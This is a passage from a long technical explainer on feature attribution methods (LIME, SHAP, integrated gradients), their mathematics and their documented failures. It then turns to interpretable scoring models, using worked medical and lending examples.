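5. Fit a linear formula, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d, where d is the number of pieces and z′ᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is off. Choose the weights w that minimise Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z′)]², and allow at most K pieces to have a weight other than zero.

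The bar chart shows the weights w. In the small model they depend on σ, and nothing about the patient or the model determines which σ is right. If σ is very large, all eight on-off combinations count equally and the weights are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. These add up to 5, but the fitted constant w₀ is −0.75, so the formula gives the patient a score of 4.25 when the real score is 5. If σ is very small, only the copies with at most one piece off matter, and the weights become 2, 3 and 3, the same as the gradients. These add up to 8, so the attribution is not complete.

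The limit K keeps the chart readable but hides how many variables the model used. If K is 10, the chart for a relapse model that adds up 1,000 weak signals will still show ten genes.

LIME can nevertheless expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified about 94% of test posts correctly. LIME's charts showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a shortcut that was not apparent from its test score. LIME cannot explain some other behaviour because of the way it divides the case. For instance, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label because the tint covers the whole image.

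### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what a group of players earns together. Applied to a model, the method treats the variables as players. It starts from the baseline, switches the variables to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each variable's changes over every possible order.

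| Order | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Whichever of b and c comes later gets the whole 3, and each comes later in half of the orders. The general formula groups the orders by which variables came before variable i:

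φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of variable i, d is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every subset S of the other variables. |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the output when only those variables are present. The factor with factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Variable b adds 3 to the output when it joins {c} or {a, c}, which have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3. It adds nothing when it joins the empty set or {a}, so its Shapley value is 3 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 1.5.

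Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never changes anything must get zero, and the shares in a sum of two games must be the sums of the shares in each. These conditions don't specify how to calculate v(S), and most models can't make a prediction when variables are missing.

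Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed filling the gap with an average prediction and called the result SHAP. If the average patient's relapse risk is 30% and this patient's is 70%, the bars add up to 40 percentage points. They also showed that a LIME-style fit yields exact Shapley values if it uses all subsets, has no limit K and gives a copy with k of its d pieces present the weight

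π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the case. This version, Kernel SHAP, is therefore complete where ordinary LIME usually isn't.

### Too many subsets

An exact calculation for a general model needs v(S) for all 2^d subsets. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 subsets, which take about 17 minutes at 1,000 subsets per second. At that rate, 30 variables take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. For 20,000 genes, the number of subsets has 6,021 digits.

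One solution is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. In the small model, b adds 0 or 3 with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1.5, and an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.15. Halving the error requires four times as many orders. With 20,000 genes, each order requires about 20,000 runs of the model, so 100 orders require about two million. Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features instead, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs for similar accuracy. Because both methods sample at random, two analyses of the same patient can give slightly different bars.

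Another solution is to group the variables. A laboratory could sort its 20,000 genes into 12 groups, such as genes for cell division and genes for immune response, which leaves only 4,096 subsets. In the small model, if b and c form one group, the group gets 3 and a gets 2, and nobody has to decide how to divide the 3 between b and c. However, the chart no longer distinguishes between genes in a group. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also scores correlated variables as one unit, to avoid counting the same signal several times, but its scores describe a whole dataset and not a single patient.

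Decision trees allow a shortcut. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in leaves, each with a number, and many models for tabular data add up hundreds of trees. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the few variables tested on the way there. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that calculates what proportion of all subsets would lead to each leaf without listing them. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the largest depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this product is about 2.3 million, even if the data contain 20,000 genes. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced D² to D, which lowers the product to 384,000.

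### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with the problem of flat regions by averaging the gradient along a path. The input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and variable i gets

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far and the integral is the average gradient over the path. In the small model, all three variables equal α along the way. The gradient for a is always 2. For b it is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the same holds for c. The attributions are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values. For the curve 1 − e^(−5x), the method gives x the full 0.993.

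The exact attributions are always complete, because the small changes along the path add up to the whole change. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. Users can measure the error by comparing the total with the true difference. With 20 steps, the formula gives b 1.575 and a total of 5.15, which is 0.15 more than the true difference of 5. The number of steps need not grow with the number of variables, which makes the method practical for images.

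Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the small model because it is a sum of products in which no variable is multiplied by itself, but they can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller number along the whole path, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that only integrated gradients meet certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meet.

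Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, with a black image as the baseline. In the resulting heat map, green marked pixels with positive attributions and red marked pixels with negative ones. The lesions had green edges and red centres, which the researchers took to mean that the network focused on the boundary. The red centres mean only that brightening those pixels from black lowered the score, on average, along the path. A doctor could easily misread them as evidence of a healthy eye.

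### Choosing a baseline

The small model and the patient are the same in every row of this table, and only the baseline changes. Within each row, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same numbers.

| Baseline (a, b, c) | Output at baseline | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 16 | −2 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −11 |

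When the baseline has c = 1, the attribution for c is zero because the patient's value is also 1. When every baseline value is 2, all three attributions are negative because the patient's values are all below 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, since it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But with that baseline, any black pixel in the image being explained gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if it is part of a haemorrhage. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. For medical scans, Sarpong and Commey have the better argument, because a dark area can be the finding.

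SHAP programs usually compare the case with a set of reference cases and average the results. For a linear model with independent variables, the attribution to variable i is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's weight for the variable and the mean is taken over the reference cases. The choice of reference cases matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. A gene that is equally active in every breast tumour may get a large attribution if the reference cases are samples of healthy tissue, but it gets none if they are other breast tumours. An oncologist who wants to know why a patient's risk is higher than other patients' needs to use other tumours as the reference cases.

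### Replacing absent variables

To calculate v(S), a program has to put something in place of the variables outside S. Independent replacement takes their values from random reference cases, whatever the patient's other values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional replacement takes them only from cases that match the patient on the variables in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

E stands for an average, x_S for the patient's values of the variables in S, X for a random reference case, X_S for that case's values of the variables in S, and X_rest for its remaining values. The two rules give the same result when the variables are independent, which is rarely true of genes or pixels.

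Suppose genes A and B are always in the same state and are each active in half of all patients. A model outputs 10 if A is active and 0 if it isn't, and it ignores B. The average output is 5, so the output for a patient with both genes active is 5 above average. Under independent replacement, all 5 is attributed to A and none to B. Under conditional replacement, knowing that either gene is active raises the expected output from 5 to 10, because the other must be active too, so each gene is attributed 2.5.

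Independent replacement shows which inputs the model responds to, so it suits someone who suspects that a model uses a laboratory artefact. Conditional replacement measures how much each variable reveals about the prediction, given how the variables vary together in real patients. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes this as a choice between attributions that are true to the model and those that are true to the data, and concludes that neither rule is right in general.

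Both rules have a drawback. Independent replacement runs the model on patients with A active and B inactive, who do not exist, and nobody knows whether the model behaves sensibly on them. Conditional replacement gives credit to a gene that the model never uses. Similarly, *MinShap* (2026) notes that in variable selection, a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once all the others are known. *RelShap* (2026) gives a case in which one variable fully determines another but not the reverse. Accounting for this moves half of the determined variable's credit to the one that determines it.

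Causal knowledge can settle some of these divisions. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the subsets that fit a known causal structure. If A controls B, A always enters before B and gets all 5 points, even under conditional replacement.

Conditional replacement is also harder to calculate, because it requires estimating how the absent variables are distributed given the present ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with large models pretrained on tabular data. With 20,000 genes and 500 patients, any such estimate requires strong assumptions, because no two patients match on more than a few genes.

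The name "SHAP value" does not show which rule a program used. Lundberg and Lee defined the values conditionally, then simplified the calculation by assuming that the variables were independent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use independent replacement by default.

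### Reading a finished attribution

Suppose a SHAP chart shows a bar of 8 percentage points for gene G, and the patient's predicted risk is 40 points above the average for a particular set of reference patients. The bar means that a particular rule for dividing those 40 points among the features assigns 8 of them to G.

More activity in G would not necessarily raise the score further. For example, suppose a model has one variable, f(x) = x(3 − x), and the baseline is zero. At x = 2 the output is 2, so x has an attribution of 2, but raising x to 3 lowers the output to 0. At x = 3 the attribution is zero, although the output is very sensitive to x there. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are general for methods like SHAP and integrated gradients.

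The bar also doesn't show that G drives the cancer, because an attribution describes only the model. Sarpong and Commey report that some published studies draw causal conclusions of this kind, and that some claim a variable with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report with its attributions. The right-hand column summarises their entries for an illustrative credit model.

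| Item to report | Credit model |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| What counts as a variable | 14 columns of a table |
| Baseline | 1,000 training cases |
| Rule for absent variables | Independent replacement |
| Path or choice of subsets | Exact tree algorithm |
| Mathematical conditions met | Completeness, symmetry and others |
| Approximation error | None |
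| Effect of randomising the model's weights | Attributions change almost completely |
| Measured faithfulness or stability | Mean squared error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. For a doctor looking at a single chart, the most useful items are probably the output, the baseline and the rule for absent variables, because a bar of 8 points has no definite meaning without them.

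## Where feature attribution fails

Suppose two genes have activities a and b, and a = b in every patient. Three laboratories train models on this data and get f = a, f = b and f = (a + b)/2. The models make identical predictions for every real patient, so no amount of patient data can show which is best. For a patient with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement both give the attributions in the table.

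| Model | Output | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row is correct for its own model, but an oncologist who sees only the first row may conclude that gene a matters and gene b doesn't, which the data don't support. Conditional replacement would give both genes 0.5 in every row, but it would then credit genes that the first two models don't use.

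This problem comes from having several equally good models. Attribution can also mislead about a single model, even when its features are unrelated. Researchers have proved an impossibility result for each problem, and the remedies differ.

### One model and one patient

Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who wants to know how a fixed model's output for one case would change if a single feature moved a little while the others stayed the same. For example, an oncologist may want to know whether more activity in gene G would raise or lower her patient's score. She has to decide from the attribution alone.

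They treat this as a hypothesis test between "the score rises" and "the score falls". Specificity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the score does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it does fall. Both are measured on the model for which her way of reading attributions does worst. Tossing a coin gives her 50% on each, and always answering "rises" gives her 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity. Any form of guessing gives a total of 100%, and the theorem shows that for a large class of attribution methods, no way of reading the numbers guarantees a higher total.

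The class consists of methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range in question. This is nearly always true, since one reference patient with a rather different level of G is enough. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

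A model with one feature shows why the attribution is uninformative. The patient has x = 1, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how the model's output changes between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2.

| Model | Below 0.8 | From 0.8 upwards | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | x (rising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1.5x | 2 − x (falling) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 − 1.5x | x (rising) | 2 | 1 | −1 |

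Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. P and Q therefore get the same attribution even though they do opposite things near the patient, and P and R get opposite attributions even though they are identical there. A developer could produce any attribution by changing the model only far from the patient, without affecting its outputs for patients like her. The same construction works with many features, because the model can ignore all but one.

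The plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for P, −1 for Q and 1 for R, which is correct in all three cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes it can fail, as it did on the flat curve 1 − e^(−5x).

A worst-case theorem might depend on unusual models that training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested simpler and more typical ones. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they proved that for certain baselines the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular, three image) and applied attribution methods to 20 test cases per network. They found the true answers by moving one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the output. In almost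 every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both on which direction raised the output and on whether the output responded much. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on images, but that result deserves less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely read a heat map one pixel at a time.

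People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem may not strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a trial either keeps a rule or drops it, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose that adding rule A improves the result by 2 points when rule B is absent and worsens it by 2 points when B is present. If these are the only two rules, the Shapley value of A is the average of the two changes, which is zero, even though A changes the result in both cases.

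The oncologist's laboratory could test the model more directly by changing G in the patient's data, leaving the other 19,999 genes alone, and running the model again to see what happens to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a response shrinks by a constant factor with each extra run at a random value. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark in an image, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so nobody could search all combinations of 20,000 genes this way.

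The theorem does not rule out accurate attribution for linear models, where all the usual methods recover the right answer. It doesn't cover LIME, Grad-CAM or gradients, which are not both complete and linear, although the experiments show that gradients and LIME can fail too. It also leaves open whether further knowledge about how training shapes a model could make SHAP reliable. The theorem concerns what the model would do if a feature changed, not how to divide the difference between a patient's score and the baseline score among the features, which a complete method does by definition.

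### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine feature attribution across many models. They wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both. Their own result doesn't depend on this error.

Imagine that a team trains a model, ranks the features by the average size of their attributions over all patients, and later retrains with a different random seed. Caraker and colleagues define three things the team might want from the ranking:

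- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the current model gives that feature the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.)

No ranking can have all three properties if two equally good models put some pair in opposite orders, as f = a and f = b do. A complete ranking has to put one gene first, say a. If it is stable, it also puts a first for f = b, but to be faithful to f = b it has to put b first. Starting with b leads to the same contradiction with f = a. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

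The proof is only a few lines long because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The result's practical importance depends on how often training produces models that differ on the order, and by how much.

Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, divides credit between two equally useful features with a correlation of r. The feature that the first tree happens to use absorbs the signal they share. This leaves only the part of the other feature that the first can't predict, which has a variance of 1 − r². The first feature should then get 1/(1 − r²) times as much credit as the other. With r = 0.9, this ratio is 1/0.19, or 5.26, so 84 of every 100 splits would use the first feature and 16 the other.

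At r = 0.9, the measured ratios are much lower than the formula predicts: 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees of depth 3, 1.90 for depth 6 and 2.49 for depth 10. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. With a correction for this, fitted to the data, the formula gives about 1.95 for single-split trees. The deepest trees had a ratio of 2.23 even at r = 0.3, where the formula gives 1.10, so correlation can't be the main cause there. The formula therefore predicts the size of the imbalance poorly, but an imbalance of any size is enough to reverse a ranking.

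Reversals are easy to find in real data. In a standard dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues retrained the model, the order of importance of these two measurements flipped in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. In their first analysis, 37% of all pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, but some of the variation arose because each retrained model had its own test patients. When all the models shared one test set, the figure fell to 23%.

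Calculating SHAP values can also add noise. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit model for which two runs of an approximate SHAP program, with different random seeds, list different important features. To separate this noise from the effect of retraining, Caraker and colleagues calculated SHAP values 20 times for one neural network trained on the tumour data. The order was unstable for 11% of pairs, or 4% with more background cases, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

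Individual explanations change with the model too. In a simulated lending process with 25 models, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender happened to use for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each and compared how the models ordered pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

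One unstable pair of features is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The 68% figure is therefore not the share of attribution rankings that are wrong. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often misses a pair that is only just unstable. But stable pairs can also be counted as unstable, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of pairs. By their figures, a pair whose order flips in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With 30 such pairs, if they were independent, there would be about a 90% chance of at least one crossing it.

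The coin toss also requires that swapping the two features would leave the statistics of the data unchanged, which is seldom true of real features. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none flipped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. For instance, a borrower's age contributed about three times as much as the length of their credit history.

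The risk that a model reverses the order of two features depends on the average gap between their attributions, relative to how much that gap varies from model to model. If the average gap is one standard deviation, about 16% of models will reverse the order, and if it is two, about 2% will. The impossibility result holds in both cases, but a fixed ranking that is wrong for 2% of models is good enough for most purposes.

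It is unclear how much the true effects must differ for a ranking to be stable. In one of Caraker and colleagues' simulations at r = 0.9, the ranking never reversed when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9. In another, with the same correlation and the same difference of 0.2, it reversed 48% of the time.

### Averaging and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie where the average gap between two features is small compared with its uncertainty. The ties are essential because if two features are interchangeable, the order of their averages is random no matter how many models are used.

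On simulated data with r = 0.9, averaging attributions over 25 models cut the rate of ranking reversals within groups of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging worked less well for the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area". Their average attributions were 0.940 and 0.901, so there was probably a small real difference, but their order still differed between averages of 25 models 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but this is little evidence of stability because the experiment had only 50 models, so only one such average was possible. According to Caraker and colleagues' own formula, ranking this pair reliably takes about 120 models.

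Training 120 boosted-tree models on a few hundred patients takes little compute, but training even 25 large image networks may take a lot. An averaged ranking also describes what models of this kind tend to use, but the hospital runs only one of them. If the oncologist wants to know what her patient's score depended on, she needs the attribution for the model that produced it, preferably with a warning about which bars would change after retraining. Averaging over retrained models also doesn't solve the problem Bilodeau and colleagues describe, which arises within each model.

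### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what an image network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and redrew the map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes it should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Guided Backpropagation seems to work largely as an edge detector, tracing outlines in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

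In a related test, Kavak and Wachinger (*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, 2026) kept the network intact and compared the map for the correct answer with the map for a random wrong one. On their scale, 1 means the two maps are identical. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.98 and Deconvolution, an older, related method, scored 0.9999, while integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.61. For a picture of a wolf, Guided Backpropagation would therefore produce almost the same map whether the user asked for evidence of a wolf or of a toaster.

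A Guided Backpropagation map can look plausible to a zoologist without being faithful to the network, meaning that it doesn't show which pixels the network's output depends on. Kavak and Wachinger found that the brightest pixel fell inside the object in 84% of these maps, compared with 71% for integrated gradients. But the values in the Guided Backpropagation maps had essentially no correlation with how much the network's output fell when the researchers removed the pixels.

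These checks can rule out an attribution method, but passing them proves little, because an attribution map can change with the network's weights and still describe them badly. Searches for concepts inside a network need similar controls.

### Disagreement between methods

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared different explanation methods on the same predictions. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study used six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also found that data scientists often settle such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb.

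Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the model 2a + 3bc, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the gradients for a, b and c are 2, 3 and 3, so a ranks last. The Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so a ranks first. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, while Shapley values divide the model's output among the inputs. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful to the model, because they may share an assumption.

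When attribution methods disagree, whoever supplies the explanation can choose among them, as the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg pointed out in a 2023 talk that Jessica described on a statistics blog. A lender that doesn't want a rejected applicant to learn what would have changed the decision can pick whichever method produces the most convenient chart. The chart might be faithful by some definition and still hide what the applicant needs to know. Von Luxburg concluded that a legal right to an explanation offers little protection when the two sides' interests conflict.

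### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and the team measured how well the highlighted regions matched the outlines. For comparison, another group of radiologists marked the same images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but every method did worse than these radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

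The benchmark shows that a radiologist shouldn't use these maps to find the edges of a lesion. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the network, because the network may have used something outside the lesion's outline, as the wolf classifier used the snow.

### Inputs that never occur

Many attributions depend on how the model behaves on patients who could not exist, and this can distort them badly. A fourth model of the two matching genes is f = a + 5(a − b). The term in brackets is zero for every real patient, so the predictions match those of f = a. But for the patient with a = b = 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement give 6 to a and −5 to b. With 500 in place of 5, they would give 501 and −500. An oncologist would see two genes with large, opposing effects, although this opposition never appears in real patients.

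Training usually discourages such large weights, but the patient data can't rule them out. A developer could also add them on purpose. Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. Running the model repeatedly has a related weakness, because changing G alone may create a patient who could not exist.

For images, several teams have tried to solve the problem with generative models, which learn to produce realistic pictures. Their versions of integrated gradients follow a curved path from random noise through more realistic images, instead of the usual straight line from a black image. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this changes both the baseline and the path. For a fixed baseline, the total to be divided is also fixed, so a different path can only move credit between pixels.

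To find out which change helped, the researchers simplified the method in stages. They tested it on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, using two classifiers and up to nine measures of quality, for a total of 48 comparisons for each of two generative models. The table shows how often the simpler version was significantly better, not detectably different, or worse.

| Simplification | Flow model: better / no difference / worse | Diffusion model: better / no difference / worse |
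|---|---|---|
| Straighten the generated path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Then swap the generated baselines between images | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the whole procedure with a straight line from random noise | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The flow model's curved paths did slightly better than straight ones, and on one measure they did better in all six settings. Otherwise the generative methods added little, and a straight line from random noise mostly did as well or better. Averaging over 16 random baselines gave the best results overall. Random noise is no more realistic than a black image, so the generative methods probably helped mostly because they dropped the black baseline.

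Realistic paths may not be enough, and the model f = a + 5(a − b) suggests one reason. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through patients whose two genes match, yet the attributions are still 6 for a and −5 for b. At each point on the line, the gradient measures how the output would change if one gene changed alone, which is already an unrealistic change.

Even the best method was far from accurate. Kavak and Wachinger removed random sets of pixels and compared the fall in the output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The correlation was 0.21 with 16 random baselines, 0.07 with the flow model and 0.02 with a black baseline. These tests also produce off-distribution images, because they fill the removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. That colour is closer to the average of the noise than to black, which may favour the noise baselines. The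 study did not include medical scans.

### Uses that survive

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that many of these failures come from using it for questions it cannot answer. SHAP correctly calculates Shapley values for the model it is given, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank has to account for the difference between an applicant's score from one deployed model and the average score of a stated reference group, it can legitimately use a complete attribution to divide that difference among the features, provided it also states how it replaced absent features.

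Attribution also works well for simple models. In the talk that Jessica reports, von Luxburg said that SHAP recovers the right answer when a model adds up a separate curve for each feature. If features interact only in pairs, an extended version that also assigns numbers to pairs can represent the model faithfully. But people can usually understand such models without attribution. For 20,000 genes, the extended version would need about 200 million numbers for the pairs alone, while ordinary SHAP combines all of those interactions into one number per gene.

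Total attributions for groups of related features are more reliable than attributions for single features. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations at r = 0.9, features from the same correlated group changed places 48% of the time, compared with less than 2% for features from different groups. They recommend reporting the group's total and treating its members as interchangeable. For the relapse score, "genes for cell division" is therefore likely to be a more stable explanation than any single gene.

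Attribution can suggest what to test. When LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", the result was useful because a developer could delete the word and see whether the answer changed. A suspicious feature with a large attribution is worth testing in this way, but a small attribution does not rule out that the model relies on the feature. If the hospital wants to know whether the relapse model responds to how a laboratory handles its samples, it should send parts of the same tumour to two laboratories and compare the scores.

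## Readable models and explanations by example

Attribution methods explain a black-box model after it has been trained. A laboratory could instead train a model that people can read and that needs no separate explanation. Or it could keep the black box and explain a result by showing the oncologist other cases, such as past patients who resemble hers, or a version of her patient's data altered so that the score would change.

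### Short scores and rule lists

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Three of its five items concern prior arrests and add a point each. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. With s points, the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores two points, which gives a risk of 73%.

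Physicians have made hundreds of such scores by hand, but a program chose the items and points in this one from data. A related program, CORELS, finds the list of if-then rules f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that the rules have similar error rates to COMPAS, a secret commercial score used by US courts. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers per person. If each answer had a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of the questionnaires would contain at least one error.

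The search gets hard when there are many variables, since there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick five genes out of 20,000. A sparse score can also leave out too much. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent weak signals, the sum of all of them was right 94% of the time. With a penalty of one percentage point of accuracy per variable, the best score would keep only one signal and be right 52% of the time, because adding a second would improve accuracy by just 0.8 points. Signals from real genes overlap far more than those in the example. A single index of cell division held most of the predictive value of the breast cancer signatures, so a short score might lose little accuracy in that case.

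### One curve per variable

An additive model can use more variables because a reader can look at them one at a time. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, which a program can draw as a heat map. The function g turns a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise of 1 in a curve multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The program fits the single curves first, using many small decision trees. It then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps as many as improve predictions on held-out data.

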